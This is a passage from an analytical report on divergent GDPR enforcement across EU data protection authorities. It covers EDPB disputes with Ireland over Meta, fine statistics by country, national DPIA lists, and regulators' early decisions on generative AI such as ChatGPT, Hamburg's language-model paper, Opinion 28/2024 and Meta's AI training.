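Several authorities also argued that the Irish authority had not collected enough facts. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as a person's religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Companies need a specific exception to use such data, and performing a contract isn't one. In the Instagram case, the authorities of Austria, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain said the Irish authority should have examined whether Meta was using such data. France's authority pointed out that people can put these details in their profiles. The Dutch authority mentioned photographs that Meta might have processed with facial recognition.

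In September 2022 the EDPB's secretariat asked the Irish authority for documents from its investigation, including letters about the investigation's scope. The Irish authority declined, saying that the EDPB already had enough material to decide the objections. It was also concerned that the EDPB might rely on documents that nobody had put to Meta as part of an allegation.

The EDPB ordered a new investigation, which by the Irish authority's account was to cover all of Facebook's and Instagram's data processing. The Irish authority left this order out of its final decisions and objected on its website that the EDPB "does not have a general supervision role akin to national courts". It added that the EDPB could not direct a national authority to conduct an "open-ended and speculative investigation", and it described the order as a possible "overreach". It took this argument to the General Court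 and lost in January 2025.

The EDPB had ordered a similar investigation of WhatsApp. After the judgment, Max Schrems, honorary chair of noyb, the privacy group behind the complaints, said the Meta cases would restart "from square one", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Irish authority's concern about an order covering a company's entire operations was reasonable, but it had created part of the difficulty itself by not establishing which kinds of data Meta used before ruling that Meta did not need consent.

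### How large a fine should be

All the authorities agreed that Meta had broken the law in the case that led to what was then the largest GDPR fine. Meta had continued to transfer Facebook users' data to the United States after the Court of Justice ruled in July 2020 on the risks of such transfers. In its draft decision of July 2022, the Irish authority proposed to suspend the transfers but not to fine Meta, because it considered that anything beyond the suspension would go further than was "appropriate, proportionate and necessary" (Data Protection Commission, 2023). Four of the 47 authorities objected. All four wanted a fine, and two also wanted an order covering the data that Meta had already transferred.

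The EDPB agreed with the authorities that had objected, and the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion. The EDPB's chair, Andrea Jelinek, called the infringement very serious because the transfers were systematic, repetitive and continuous (*1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook*, 2023).

In the advertising cases, the authorities agreed that Meta had failed to inform users properly but disagreed about how large the fines should be. Germany's authorities calculated that €23 million, the top of the proposed range for Instagram, was about 0.03% of the Meta group's annual turnover and 0.72% of the maximum fine. The Dutch authority observed that Meta would earn the money back in a few hours, and Norway's noted that the company had already set aside €1 billion for risks that included data protection fines.

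France's authority compared Ireland's proposed fine with the €50 million it had fined Google in 2019. The French fine took account only of users in France, while the Irish one covered users across Europe. The French and Italian authorities cited the €746 million fine that Luxembourg's authority had imposed on Amazon in 2021. The Irish authority replied that it had applied every criterion in the GDPR, and that a fine in the proposed range would be financially meaningful and attract significant publicity.

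This dispute was partly about how severe the penalty should be, which is a matter of enforcement, and partly about what the law means. The GDPR requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The objectors measured dissuasion against the company's income, while the Irish authority also counted the damage to the company's reputation. Authorities that agree on all the facts can therefore set very different fines, in this case zero or €1.2 billion.

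### How often the EDPB overruled Ireland

In *5 years*, a report for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, Ryan (2023) wrote that the EDPB had overruled 75% of Ireland's decisions in cross-border investigations and demanded tougher enforcement. The EDPB had overruled only one other country, in a single case.

The 75% comes from eight Irish decisions, six of which the EDPB had overruled. Ryan counted the five decisions in the EDPB's register on 9 May 2023 that followed an investigation, plus three from January 2023 that the register did not yet include. He excluded "amicable resolutions", in which the authority closes a complaint by settlement. He also wrote that the share would be 88% without the three added decisions, but no whole number of overrulings out of five gives 88%.

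In late May the EDPB told the Council that it had recategorised one earlier decision, which added it to the register. The ICCL's *5 years* (2023) page now gives 67%, which matches six out of nine. With so few decisions, a single case can move the percentage by eight points.

By contrast, The Irish Times reported in January 2023 that the EDPB had overruled a lead authority in only six of more than 500 cross-border cases, or about 1%. That figure covers every country, while Ryan's 75% covers only Irish decisions after investigations. Ryan's figure therefore excludes much of Ireland's work, since the authority settled 83% of its cross-border complaints amicably. Together, the figures show that most cases never cause a serious dispute, but that Ireland's decisions in contested investigations often did.

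Neither percentage measures how often Ireland misread the law. Three of the six overrulings raised much the same question about contracts, and some of the others were partly or mainly about fines. The EDPB also rejected many of the objections in the Meta cases, as the Irish authority pointed out. But the EDPB overruled Ireland six times and all the other countries combined only once, which is a large difference even considering that Ireland handles the most contentious companies.

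Helen Dixon, then Ireland's data protection commissioner, rejected the ICCL's report in a television interview on 22 May 2023. According to the ICCL's *Statement on remarks by Data Protection Commissioner on RTE Six One News* (2023), she disputed that other authorities had "overruled" her office and said of the figures, "I'm not sure it is even a statistic". The ICCL replied that under Article 65 the EDPB's decision overrides the lead authority's. Dixon's doubt about the number was fair because its denominator was tiny, but her objection to "overruled" was weaker because her office had to adopt findings it had argued against.

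Jelinek was more conciliatory, telling The Irish Times that the decisions were not an attack on the Irish authority and reflected the concentration of technology companies in Ireland and the time new cross-border powers need to settle. The Irish authority also emphasised agreement. Law firm Pinsent Masons reported that, according to the authority's annual report for 2022, most of the other authorities had agreed with its approach in every draft that year. This presumably counts authorities that raised no objection, and such a count can mislead, since there were 25 votes against Ireland's position that December.

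### Whether Ireland has moved towards the others

The EDPB's most recent binding decisions against Ireland date from 2023. New commissioners took over the Irish authority in February 2024, and the ICCL's *Irish Big Tech enforcement in 2023* (2024) said that the next annual report would show whether conflict with other authorities had fallen. It did fall, at least in the sense that no Irish draft went to an EDPB vote in 2024 or 2025. The other authorities therefore either did not object to the drafts of Ireland's large decisions on LinkedIn and Meta in 2024 and TikTok in 2025, or settled their objections with Ireland.

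The Irish authority now seems willing to impose fines on a scale that it used to resist, perhaps partly because it expects larger fines to draw fewer objections from the other authorities. A&L Goodbody's *Data protection*, a law firm's review, puts Ireland's fines for 2024 at more than €652 million, and no binding decision forced any of them up. In 2022 the Irish authority thought €59 million was enough for Facebook and Instagram together and that the data transfers needed no fine. The later cases involved different breaches, so the amounts are not directly comparable.

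It is harder to tell whether Ireland has changed its reading of the law. After December 2022 it could no longer accept Meta's contract argument, whatever it thought of the reasoning, and it was in court contesting the EDPB's power over investigations until January 2025. The absence of disputes shows that Ireland followed the settled interpretation, but not how it would interpret a question the EDPB had not yet addressed.

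A smaller caseload does not explain the years without a vote. According to McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, cross-border cases rose by about 18% in 2025 and one-stop-shop procedures by about 32%, without producing a vote.

The pause ended on 28 May 2026, in a case that did not involve Ireland. noyb had complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of an individual about cookie banners on the website of VRT, a Belgian public broadcaster. Belgium's authority proposed to dismiss the complaint as an abuse of the right to complain, and the Austrian authority objected. The EDPB (2026) found no abuse and told the Belgian authority to assess the complaint on its merits and submit a new draft.

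The Belgian authority responded very differently from how Ireland's had in 2022. In *European data protection authorities ask the Belgian DPA to investigate a complaint*, it welcomed the chance to hear the other authorities' opinions and described the dispute procedure as important for consistency. It had much less at stake, since the order concerned one broadcaster's cookie banner rather than the entire operations of Facebook and Instagram.

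## GDPR differences that never reached the European board

A dispute reaches the EDPB only when data protection authorities cannot agree on a draft decision in a cross-border case. Much of their work, such as deciding domestic cases, rejecting complaints and publishing guidance, involves no such dispute, so they can apply the GDPR differently without the EDPB voting.

### Domestic cases, inaction and guidance

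Domestic cases can raise questions that matter in other countries. The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* summarises one in which Austria's authority examined the use of Microsoft 365 in schools. In October 2025 the authority ordered access to personal data, proper information for the people concerned, and the erasure of cookies the service did not technically need. Schools in other countries use the same software, but their regulators had no formal say because this was a national case.

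In the same month, Denmark's authority accepted that the public broadcaster DR could make people create an account before streaming its programmes, although it reprimanded DR for also demanding their names. Two months later the EDPB adopted recommendations, still open to consultation, that online shops should generally let people buy without an account, with exceptions such as subscriptions. The two positions don't conflict, because a broadcaster is not a shop. But the Danish authority had ruled on compulsory accounts before any European guidance existed even on the related question of online shops, and nobody had to compare the two positions.

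Inaction is harder for other regulators to challenge. In a cross-border case, other authorities can object to the dismissal of a complaint, as Austria's authority did over VRT's cookie banner. In a domestic case, the complainant can only go to a national court. If an authority never opens an inquiry into a practice, there is no draft decision for others to object to. Other authorities can ask the EDPB for an opinion on a question that affects several countries, but the opinion is not binding.

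Most national guidance, however, escapes review because authorities don't have to submit it to the EDPB. Article 64 of the GDPR requires an authority to obtain the EDPB's opinion before it adopts any of six kinds of measure, including codes of conduct and criteria for certification bodies, but not before it publishes an ordinary guidance note on cookies or security cameras. The EDPB issued 217 of these opinions between 2018 and the end of 2025. It planned to add a form to its website in early 2026 on which people can report inconsistencies between national guidance and its own, which suggests that it expected some reports.

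### Fines by country in 2025

The annual report's table of fines covers the 27 member states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Together their authorities imposed 2,161 fines worth €1.16 billion. The text above the table gives a total of €1.15 billion. The difference of about €15 million almost exactly matches Poland's entry, so the total in the text may leave Poland out. The averages below use the table's figures.

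| Country | Number of fines | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 4 | €530,773,000 | €133 million |
| France | 84 | €486,854,500 | €5.8 million |
| Germany | 499 | €48,117,083 | €96,400 |
| Spain | 324 | €45,203,465 | €140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €14,977,860 | €78,800 |
| Slovakia | 542 | €468,953 | €865 |
| Romania | 102 | €437,000 | €4,280 |

Ireland and France account for 88% of the total value of fines, while Slovakia imposed the largest number. These figures don't establish that Ireland is now the strictest regulator in Europe or that Slovakia is the most active.

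Ireland's total depends almost entirely on where one company has its EU establishment. Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* notes that €530 million of it came from a single fine on TikTok for unlawful transfers of personal data to China. The other three Irish fines come to €773,000, slightly less than the total for Bulgaria's 81 fines. The TikTok case was also cross-border, so other authorities could have objected to the draft decision. The largest number in the table is therefore not evidence of a purely national difference.

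The kinds of case differ too. A Slovak fine of a few hundred euros probably punishes something that another authority would close with a reprimand or never investigate. The GDPR also allows some national rules to differ. Each country may decide whether its regulator can fine public bodies. Bulgaria's can, and in 2025 it fined the national Registry Agency and a municipality €2,556 each. In Denmark, courts impose the fines. A Danish district court fined the furniture company ILVA about €13,300 for keeping personal data too long, in a case that ran from 2018 to 2025. The table gives the same amount as Denmark's total for the year.

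Policy explains some of the remaining differences, because authorities can choose from several sanctions. In the Microsoft case, the Austrian authority issued orders. Belgium's authority reprimanded Google for refusing to remove two links to outdated allegations from its search results. Neither decision adds to the fines table, though an order to change a product can cost a company more than a fine.

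Comparing countries of similar size removes some of these complications. Seven EU countries have roughly 9 to 12 million inhabitants, and none of them has a concentration of technology companies close to Ireland's.

| Country | Number of fines | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 65 | €255,000 | €3,920 |
| Austria | 58 | €145,590 | €2,510 |
| Greece | 24 | €1,582,000 | €65,900 |
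| Czech Republic | 5 | €141,000 | €28,200 |
| Belgium | 4 | €75,700 | €18,900 |
| Sweden | 3 | €23,350 | €7,780 |
| Portugal | 2 | €47,500 | €23,800 |

Hungary's authority fined more than thirty times as often as Portugal's. The number of fines is probably a better basis for comparison than their total value, because a single decision can reorder the totals. One fine of €131,000 on a real estate company makes up nearly all of the Czech total. Organisations in Hungary are unlikely to break the law thirty times as often as those in Portugal, so the gap probably reflects differences in policy, staff, procedure and the number of complaints. These causes cannot be separated using one year of data. McCann FitzGerald describes the overall pattern as a divergence between authorities that impose a few very large fines and those that impose many smaller ones.

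A proper statistical comparison would control for the type of breach, the company's turnover, the number of people affected and the authority's budget, none of which are in the EDPB's table. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a disputed cross-border case, in which several authorities assess the same company using the same case file. Location and case type cannot explain, for example, why Ireland disagreed with four other authorities about fining Meta for Facebook's data transfers. But because these cases reach the EDPB only when authorities disagree, they are good evidence that policies differ and poor evidence of how often.

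### National lists of high-risk processing

Besides fines, the GDPR lets national authorities help decide which activities are risky enough to need extra precautions, which is closer to the AI Act's classification of systems than fining is. Under Article 35, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a documented analysis of the risks and the measures against them, before it starts processing that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people. The article gives three examples, including large-scale systematic monitoring of public areas, and requires each national authority to publish a list of further types of processing that need a DPIA.

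Each authority drafted its own list, but all of them started from guidance that the EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, published before the GDPR applied. SCL's *When to Conduct DPIAs* explains that this guidance sets out nine criteria for spotting high risk, including sensitive data, large scale and vulnerable people. Processing that meets two of the criteria will usually need an assessment. The authorities also had to take account of national law and local conditions.

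By September 2018, 22 of the EU's then 28 member states had submitted drafts. Privacy World's *EDPB tries to sort out the DPIA disaccord* (2018) names the 22, and the missing six are Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. According to *European Data Protection Board met on the 25th and 26th September* (2018), a report by the marketing trade association FEDMA, the drafts contained 260 types of processing, about 12 per country.

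An authority must submit its list to the EDPB for an opinion if the list covers activities that reach people in several member states. The EDPB adopted 22 opinions that September, one for each draft. Its stated aim, quoted in the IAPP's *What's subject to a DPIA under the GDPR*, was to avoid significant inconsistencies rather than to create "a single EU list". The opinions covered topics including biometric, genetic and location data, employee monitoring and the use of new technology.

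Mondaq's *Data Protection Impact Assessment EDPB's Opinion On The Italian Draft List* explains that the EDPB told authorities to add certain types of processing to their lists and to remove criteria that did not necessarily create a high risk. For example, Clarip's *EDPB Releases Comments on DPIA Requirements under Article 35.4* reports that the EDPB asked the Belgian authority to limit its entry on implants to health data. The EDPB also asked authorities to refer clearly to the Working Party's criteria in their lists.

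An authority then had two weeks to tell the EDPB whether it would amend its draft. The opinions were not binding, but under Articles 64 and 65 an authority that refuses to follow one can face a binding decision. None of the EDPB's binding decisions has concerned a list. This procedure had advantages over the handling of the Meta cases because the EDPB saw the national positions before the authorities applied them, and saw nearly all of them at the same time.

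The lists still differed afterwards. Mondaq's *EDPB adopts opinions on national DPIA lists in the EU* says that they could not be identical, because authorities had to consider their own national context and legislation. The differences had less practical effect than they might suggest, because the lists are not exhaustive. A company whose activity is missing from one country's list must still apply the general test, and may well reach the same answer. The main difference is in certainty, since the company knows that a listed activity needs an assessment but must judge an unlisted one for itself. A company that operates throughout the EU can also follow the longest list and write one assessment for all its markets.

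High-risk status under the AI Act has heavier consequences because it triggers all the duties on risk management, human oversight and robustness. But Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, is part of the law itself, so a national authority cannot add or remove entries. It can only interpret an entry broadly or narrowly when a borderline system comes up.

### The proposal for a single EU list

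In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the national lists as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The AI part of the package became the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, but the data protection part is still a proposal. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* describes it as replacing a "patchwork" of national lists with one EU-wide framework, prepared by the EDPB and adopted by the Commission. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB would draw up one list of processing that needs an assessment and another of processing that does not, along with a common template and method.

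In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, welcomed the common lists and templates (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). But they wanted the EDPB to approve the documents as well as prepare them, and they had concerns about letting the Commission modify them. The regulators therefore no longer dispute that a single list is desirable, but they disagree with the Commission about who should control it.

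The member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reports that negotiations can begin once the European Parliament has its own position. Parliament expects to settle that position in February 2027, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026). The member states rejected a single EU portal for reporting cybersecurity incidents and preferred national portals within a harmonised framework, so they can evidently support common rules and still want to keep the national offices that apply them.

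The EDPB has published a common template for data protection impact assessments, dated 14 April 2026 on its index page *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*. The template should make assessments look alike across the EU, but it does not settle which activities need one.

### What common guidelines change

Guidelines reach the domestic cases and routine decisions that the dispute procedure leaves alone. The EDPB's guidelines on calculating fines, which it adopted in final form in May 2023, are a good example because they replace a general discretion with steps:

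1. The authority identifies the breaches and works out which belong together, using the reading of Article 83(3) from the WhatsApp decision.
2. It sets a starting amount according to how serious the breach is: up to 10% of the legal maximum for low seriousness, 10 to 20% for medium and 20 to 100% for high. It can reduce this for companies with a smaller turnover.
3. It adjusts the amount for aggravating and mitigating circumstances.
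4. It checks the result against the legal maximum.
5. It considers whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

If the legal maximum is €20 million, two authorities that both rate a breach as highly serious can set a starting amount anywhere from €4 million to €20 million. But each has to explain its choice in the same terms, which makes a very low fine harder to defend. The guidelines do not oblige an authority to impose a fine, so they could bring Hungarian and Portuguese fines for the same breach closer together without affecting the gap in the number of fines, 65 against two.

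Guidelines also have to reach the people who apply them. The authorities that answered the EDPB's survey for 2025 generally publish its guidelines unchanged, and most had translated several of that year's. Respondents praised the EDPB's work for reducing fragmented interpretations of the law. This is encouraging, but more than a third of the national authorities did not reply, and they may be the ones less interested in common guidance. The survey also covered whether authorities publish the guidelines, not whether they follow them. Ireland's authority had accepted the EDPB's 2019 guidelines on contracts and still reached the opposite conclusion about Instagram.

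The EDPB checks practice more directly by having many authorities examine the same subject in the same year. In 2025, 32 authorities looked at how organisations handle requests to erase personal data, and 764 organisations answered their questions. The resulting report identifies recurring problems, makes non-binding recommendations, and maps the "extensive" national guidance and templates that already exist on this one right.

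## What happened when data protection authorities acted first on AI

Data protection authorities had no common position on language models when OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. That left room for first movers, meaning authorities that publish guidance or take a decision before the others and before EU bodies do. The authorities that have already published guidance on the AI Act are in a similar situation. Italy, Hamburg and Ireland all moved early on generative AI, and enough time has passed to see what became of their positions.

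### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a data breach let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation and ordered OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT in Italy. No regulator had yet recognised an EU establishment for OpenAI, so the company had no lead authority and the Garante could act without any other authority's agreement. In ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, OpenAI says it worked with the Garante to restore the service about a month later.

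Access Partnership's *EDPB Empowers Watchdog Status with ChatGPT Task Force* reports that authorities in Sweden, Germany and France were also looking into ChatGPT, and that Spain's authority urged the EDPB to address the lack of alignment. On 13 April 2023, two weeks after the Italian investigation began, the EDPB set up a taskforce that let the authorities cooperate and exchange information but could not decide cases.

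The taskforce published its report on 23 May 2024, almost 14 months after the Italian order, and set out shared views on the law while national investigations continued. For example, the authorities agreed that sensitive data can be publicly accessible without the person having "manifestly" made it public, which is what would allow others to use it. They also agreed to assess each stage of a model's development and use separately. The EDPB later relied on both points in its opinion on AI models, so the Italian order contributed indirectly to a common position.

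The Garante's own case went less well. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports allegations that OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 data breach, had no legal basis for training its models, informed people poorly, did not check users' ages and failed to run an earlier campaign that the Garante had ordered. OpenAI called the decision "disproportionate" and appealed. No other authority followed with a penalty, and Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action on generative AI in Europe.

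The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court relied on only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. OpenAI had created an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish authority formally recognised it as the company's EU establishment, which made the Irish authority, rather than the Garante, OpenAI's lead authority.

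The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, and it had sent Ireland the documents on the continuing ones. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion on companies that set up an EU establishment while a case is pending. Under that opinion, the case moves to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already taken a final decision. The opinion refers "mainly" to continuing breaches, which the Garante read as a limit and the court read as a description of the usual situation. The court added that an authority's power to decide cannot depend on a question about the merits, such as whether a breach has ended.

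The court's argument seems right, although it is hard on the Garante, which had opened its case lawfully. The judge split the costs because the issue was new. Other authorities investigating OpenAI had already handed their files to Ireland, so the Garante was alone in its interpretation. The court ruled against it based on a non-binding opinion, which suggests that common guidance can have a lot of influence once a court adopts it.

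PPC Land sees a structural weakness in European privacy enforcement here, because a non-EU company can change its regulator during an investigation by getting an EU establishment recognised. But if each authority kept its own case, the company would face parallel proceedings on the same facts. The court never ruled on the Garante's findings about training and transparency, and the Irish authority can still take them up.

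### Whether a language model contains personal data

Italy had acted against a service. In a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, the data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg (HmbBfDI) tried to settle the more basic question of whether a language model itself contains personal data, apart from the chatbot built around it. If it does, anyone who stores a copy needs a legal basis, and people could demand that the holder correct or erase what the model contains about them.

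The Hamburg authority concluded that a language model does not store personal data. It reasoned that software first cuts text into fragments called tokens, so that the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts billions of numbers that express which tokens tend to follow which others in a given context, and the name itself is not stored anywhere. The authority compared this with things the Court of Justice had treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of these points to a particular person or to something that belongs to them. A fragment such as "ller" does not, and the authority thought the numbers that connect it to "Mü" do not either.

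The obvious objection was that researchers had already made some models reproduce parts of their training data. The Hamburg authority replied that such attacks take expertise and money, may be illegal, and usually require access to the training data to check whether the output is genuine. Under the Court's case law, information counts as personal data only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort.

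This meant that people could exercise their rights over what goes into and comes out of a chatbot, but not over the model. It also meant that a company's use of a model would not be unlawful just because the developer had trained it unlawfully.

Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in October 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregated results. Others disagreed, even within Germany. Baden-Württemberg's authority updated its own paper in October 2024. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports the authority's view that numbers used to encode data may identify a person. A company with offices in Hamburg and Stuttgart could therefore get different answers about the same model.

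### What Opinion 28/2024 settled

On 4 September 2024, Ireland's data protection authority put four questions to the EDPB instead of publishing its own answers, noting that national authorities had no harmonised position. The EDPB adopted its reply on 17 December, three days before its extended deadline. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous.

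Some models never are. If a developer tunes a model on recordings of one person to imitate their voice, the model necessarily contains information about that person. With other models, the EDPB considered that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if nobody intended it. Such a model is anonymous only if both of these are true:

- the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant;
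- the likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident, is also insignificant.

The assessment must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB also rejected the Hamburg argument about fragments, holding that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, since software may be able to recover that connection. The burden of proof matters just as much in practice, because a company that claims its model is anonymous must document why. If the documents do not convince the authority, it can find that the company breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

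The EDPB put no figure on "insignificant". The measures it suggests, such as filtering the training data or testing the model against known attacks, are optional and do not prove that a model is anonymous. An authority may also demand more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees use. So two careful authorities could read the same test report and disagree about whether the model is anonymous.

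The other main subject was legitimate interest, the legal basis that lets a company use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people. The EDPB accepted that developers may be able to rely on it, both to train a model and to deploy it. It applied the usual test:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real. Developing a chatbot to assist users can qualify.
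2. The processing must be necessary, so an authority checks whether the company could achieve the same aim with less data or in a less intrusive way.
3. People's interests and rights must not override the company's. This depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect the use of their data, and a company can improve its case with safeguards that go beyond its existing legal duties.

National authorities do the weighing in the third step case by case. The EDPB gave them a list of things to consider, including whether the data was public, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether people knew their data was online. It expressly did not analyse several related rules, including the restrictions on sensitive data. It also planned guidelines on web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, but its secretariat still listed them as work in progress in a presentation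 the following April (EDPB, 2025).

The EDPB partly agreed with Hamburg on unlawful training. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to the model's later operation, and the original breach should not affect that operation. But if the model still contains personal data, another company that deploys it should check that the developer trained it lawfully, for example by looking at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement.

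### How much of the Hamburg position survived

The Hamburg authority helped draft the opinion and has accepted the result. In its annual report for 2025, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (HmbBfDI, 2026), it describes the opinion as continuing the debate that its own paper began, and as replacing that paper. Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor in Erlangen, writes in *AI hot mess* (2025) that Hamburg's commissioner expressly abandoned his earlier view at a court hearing in May 2025. She relies on two people who were there, one of them on the claimant's side. On either account, the authority's first position lasted less than a year.

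The Hamburg authority nevertheless still concentrates its checks on the system around the model, where its 2024 paper had located the risk to people. In October 2025 it finished examining LLMoin, a language-model system for Hamburg's public administration. It used the EDPB's opinion to consider whether unlawful training of the underlying model would affect the city's use of it. It found that filters and built-in instructions limited the risk of data extraction enough for a system with a restricted group of internal users. The authority also wrote that companies can hardly ever prove that a large language model's training was lawful, because the data usually comes from the open internet. It may therefore not press deployers very hard for the check that the EDPB wants.

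The prevailing view in Germany now seems to be that AI models can contain personal data. In July 2025 the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) opened a consultation on AI models and stated at the outset that they can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim.

### Meta's use of public posts

The first large test of the opinion was already under way. In March 2024 Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. In June the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries and asked for urgent measures. The DPC also raised concerns, and Meta agreed to pause, a decision the DPC welcomed in *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). Three months later the DPC asked the EDPB for the opinion, partly to get a Europe-wide answer to the questions Meta's plan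 had raised.

Meta revised its plan after the opinion and announced in April 2025 that training would begin on 27 May. It relied on legitimate interest and allowed users to object. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, lists the improvements Meta made after the Commission's recommendations and comments from other authorities, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form, a longer notice period, and filters on the data and the model's output. The Commission did not prohibit the training, but it required Meta to submit a report, due in October 2025, on how well the safeguards worked.

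Hamburg's authority, which supervises Meta's German office, thought that Meta should not use older posts. It accepted that legitimate interest could justify some training, with effective safeguards, but reasoned that someone who posted on Facebook in 2015 could not have foreseen that Meta would use the post to train AI ten years later. By Hamburg's account, the Irish authority seemed to share this view at first, then changed its mind a few days before the start date, after small concessions from Meta. Both authorities were applying the test in the EDPB's recent opinion, which includes people's reasonable expectations, but they reached different conclusions.

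Hamburg's authority had begun preparing to use the GDPR's urgent procedure against Meta. Meanwhile, the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop the training. The court heard Hamburg's commissioner on 22 May and refused the request the next day. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued ruling*, the court found that Meta did not need users' consent because it had a legitimate purpose, needed large amounts of data and had done enough to limit the effect on users. The court rejected the Hamburg authority's argument about older posts and followed the Irish assessment, so the summary is only partly right to present the authority as agreeing with the court.

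Hamburg's data protection authority dropped its urgent procedure against Meta on 27 May, after consulting the other German authorities, so that the EU would have a uniform assessment. Meta started training its AI the same day.

The Irish view prevailed without the authorities resolving their disagreement. Ireland had issued a statement and recommendations, not a draft decision, so the EDPB had nothing to vote on. Pesch criticises the court for giving so much weight to a one-page statement that was published the night before the hearing and cited no provision of the GDPR. Her criticism is fair, though with five days left before the training began, the court had few better sources than the lead authority. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* (2025) points out that the ruling was only a preliminary assessment and does not bind other courts.

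In August 2025 a second German court, the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein, rejected a similar request from a Dutch foundation because it came too late to be urgent. According to Hamburg's authority, the judges indicated at the hearing that they only partly shared the Cologne court's view of the GDPR. In Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe's highest court*, Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said he still believed the training should stop and expected the Court of Justice to decide the matter.

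Even if he is right, a later judgment would come too late for some of the data. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a notice to users, warned that current technology cannot remove the influence of training data from a finished model. A company that starts before the regulators agree therefore keeps much of the benefit. The Hamburg authority complained in its annual report that the urgent court proceedings had made the training seem legitimate, and that by the end of the year Ireland had still not produced the report expected in October.

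### Companies with no lead authority

Unlike Meta's case, DeepSeek's had no lead authority. When the Chinese chatbot became popular in Europe in early 2025, several national authorities opened their own proceedings, and noyb complained about transfers of personal data to China. At a meeting in February, the EDPB widened the ChatGPT taskforce to cover AI enforcement in general. According to the minutes, the taskforce would also coordinate the work on DeepSeek (EDPB, 2025). By April the EDPB's secretariat was calling it a taskforce on generative AI enforcement.

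The taskforce matters most for companies with no EU establishment. Each authority can act against such a company on its own territory without sending the others a draft decision, so nothing triggers the EDPB's dispute procedure. OpenAI was such a company when the EDPB created the taskforce, and stopped being one when Ireland recognised its subsidiary. The taskforce lets authorities compare evidence and legal views, but it cannot make them reach the same result. The EDPB also agreed to form a quick response team for urgent matters, on condition that it would not limit any authority's power to act.

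The Rome judgment puts time pressure on authorities that act first in these cases, because they can keep a case only if they finish it before the company obtains a recognised establishment elsewhere in the EU. The Garante fined OpenAI 19 months after its order, but OpenAI's establishment was recognised less than 11 months after the order.

In the table below, "copied" means that other authorities adopted the same position, "absorbed" means that the position contributed to a common one, and "reversed" means that the EDPB or a court replaced or annulled it.

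| First move | Response | Time to a common position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy stops ChatGPT (March 2023) | Inquiries elsewhere, an EDPB taskforce | Almost 14 months, until the taskforce's report | Absorbed, in part |
| Hamburg denies that language models store personal data (July 2024) | Baden-Württemberg disagrees, Ireland asks the EDPB | 5 months | Reversed as a general rule; the focus on system safeguards survives in Hamburg |
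| Ireland asks the EDPB about AI models (September 2024) | The authorities draft a joint answer | 15 weeks | Absorbed |
| Italy fines OpenAI (November 2024) | Other authorities leave their cases to Ireland | None on the merits | Reversed after 16 months, on competence alone |
| Ireland lets Meta train on public posts (May 2025) | Cologne court agrees, Hamburg drops its urgent procedure | No formal common position | Copied by the Cologne court; Hamburg still disagrees |

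## Who enforces the AI Act in each country

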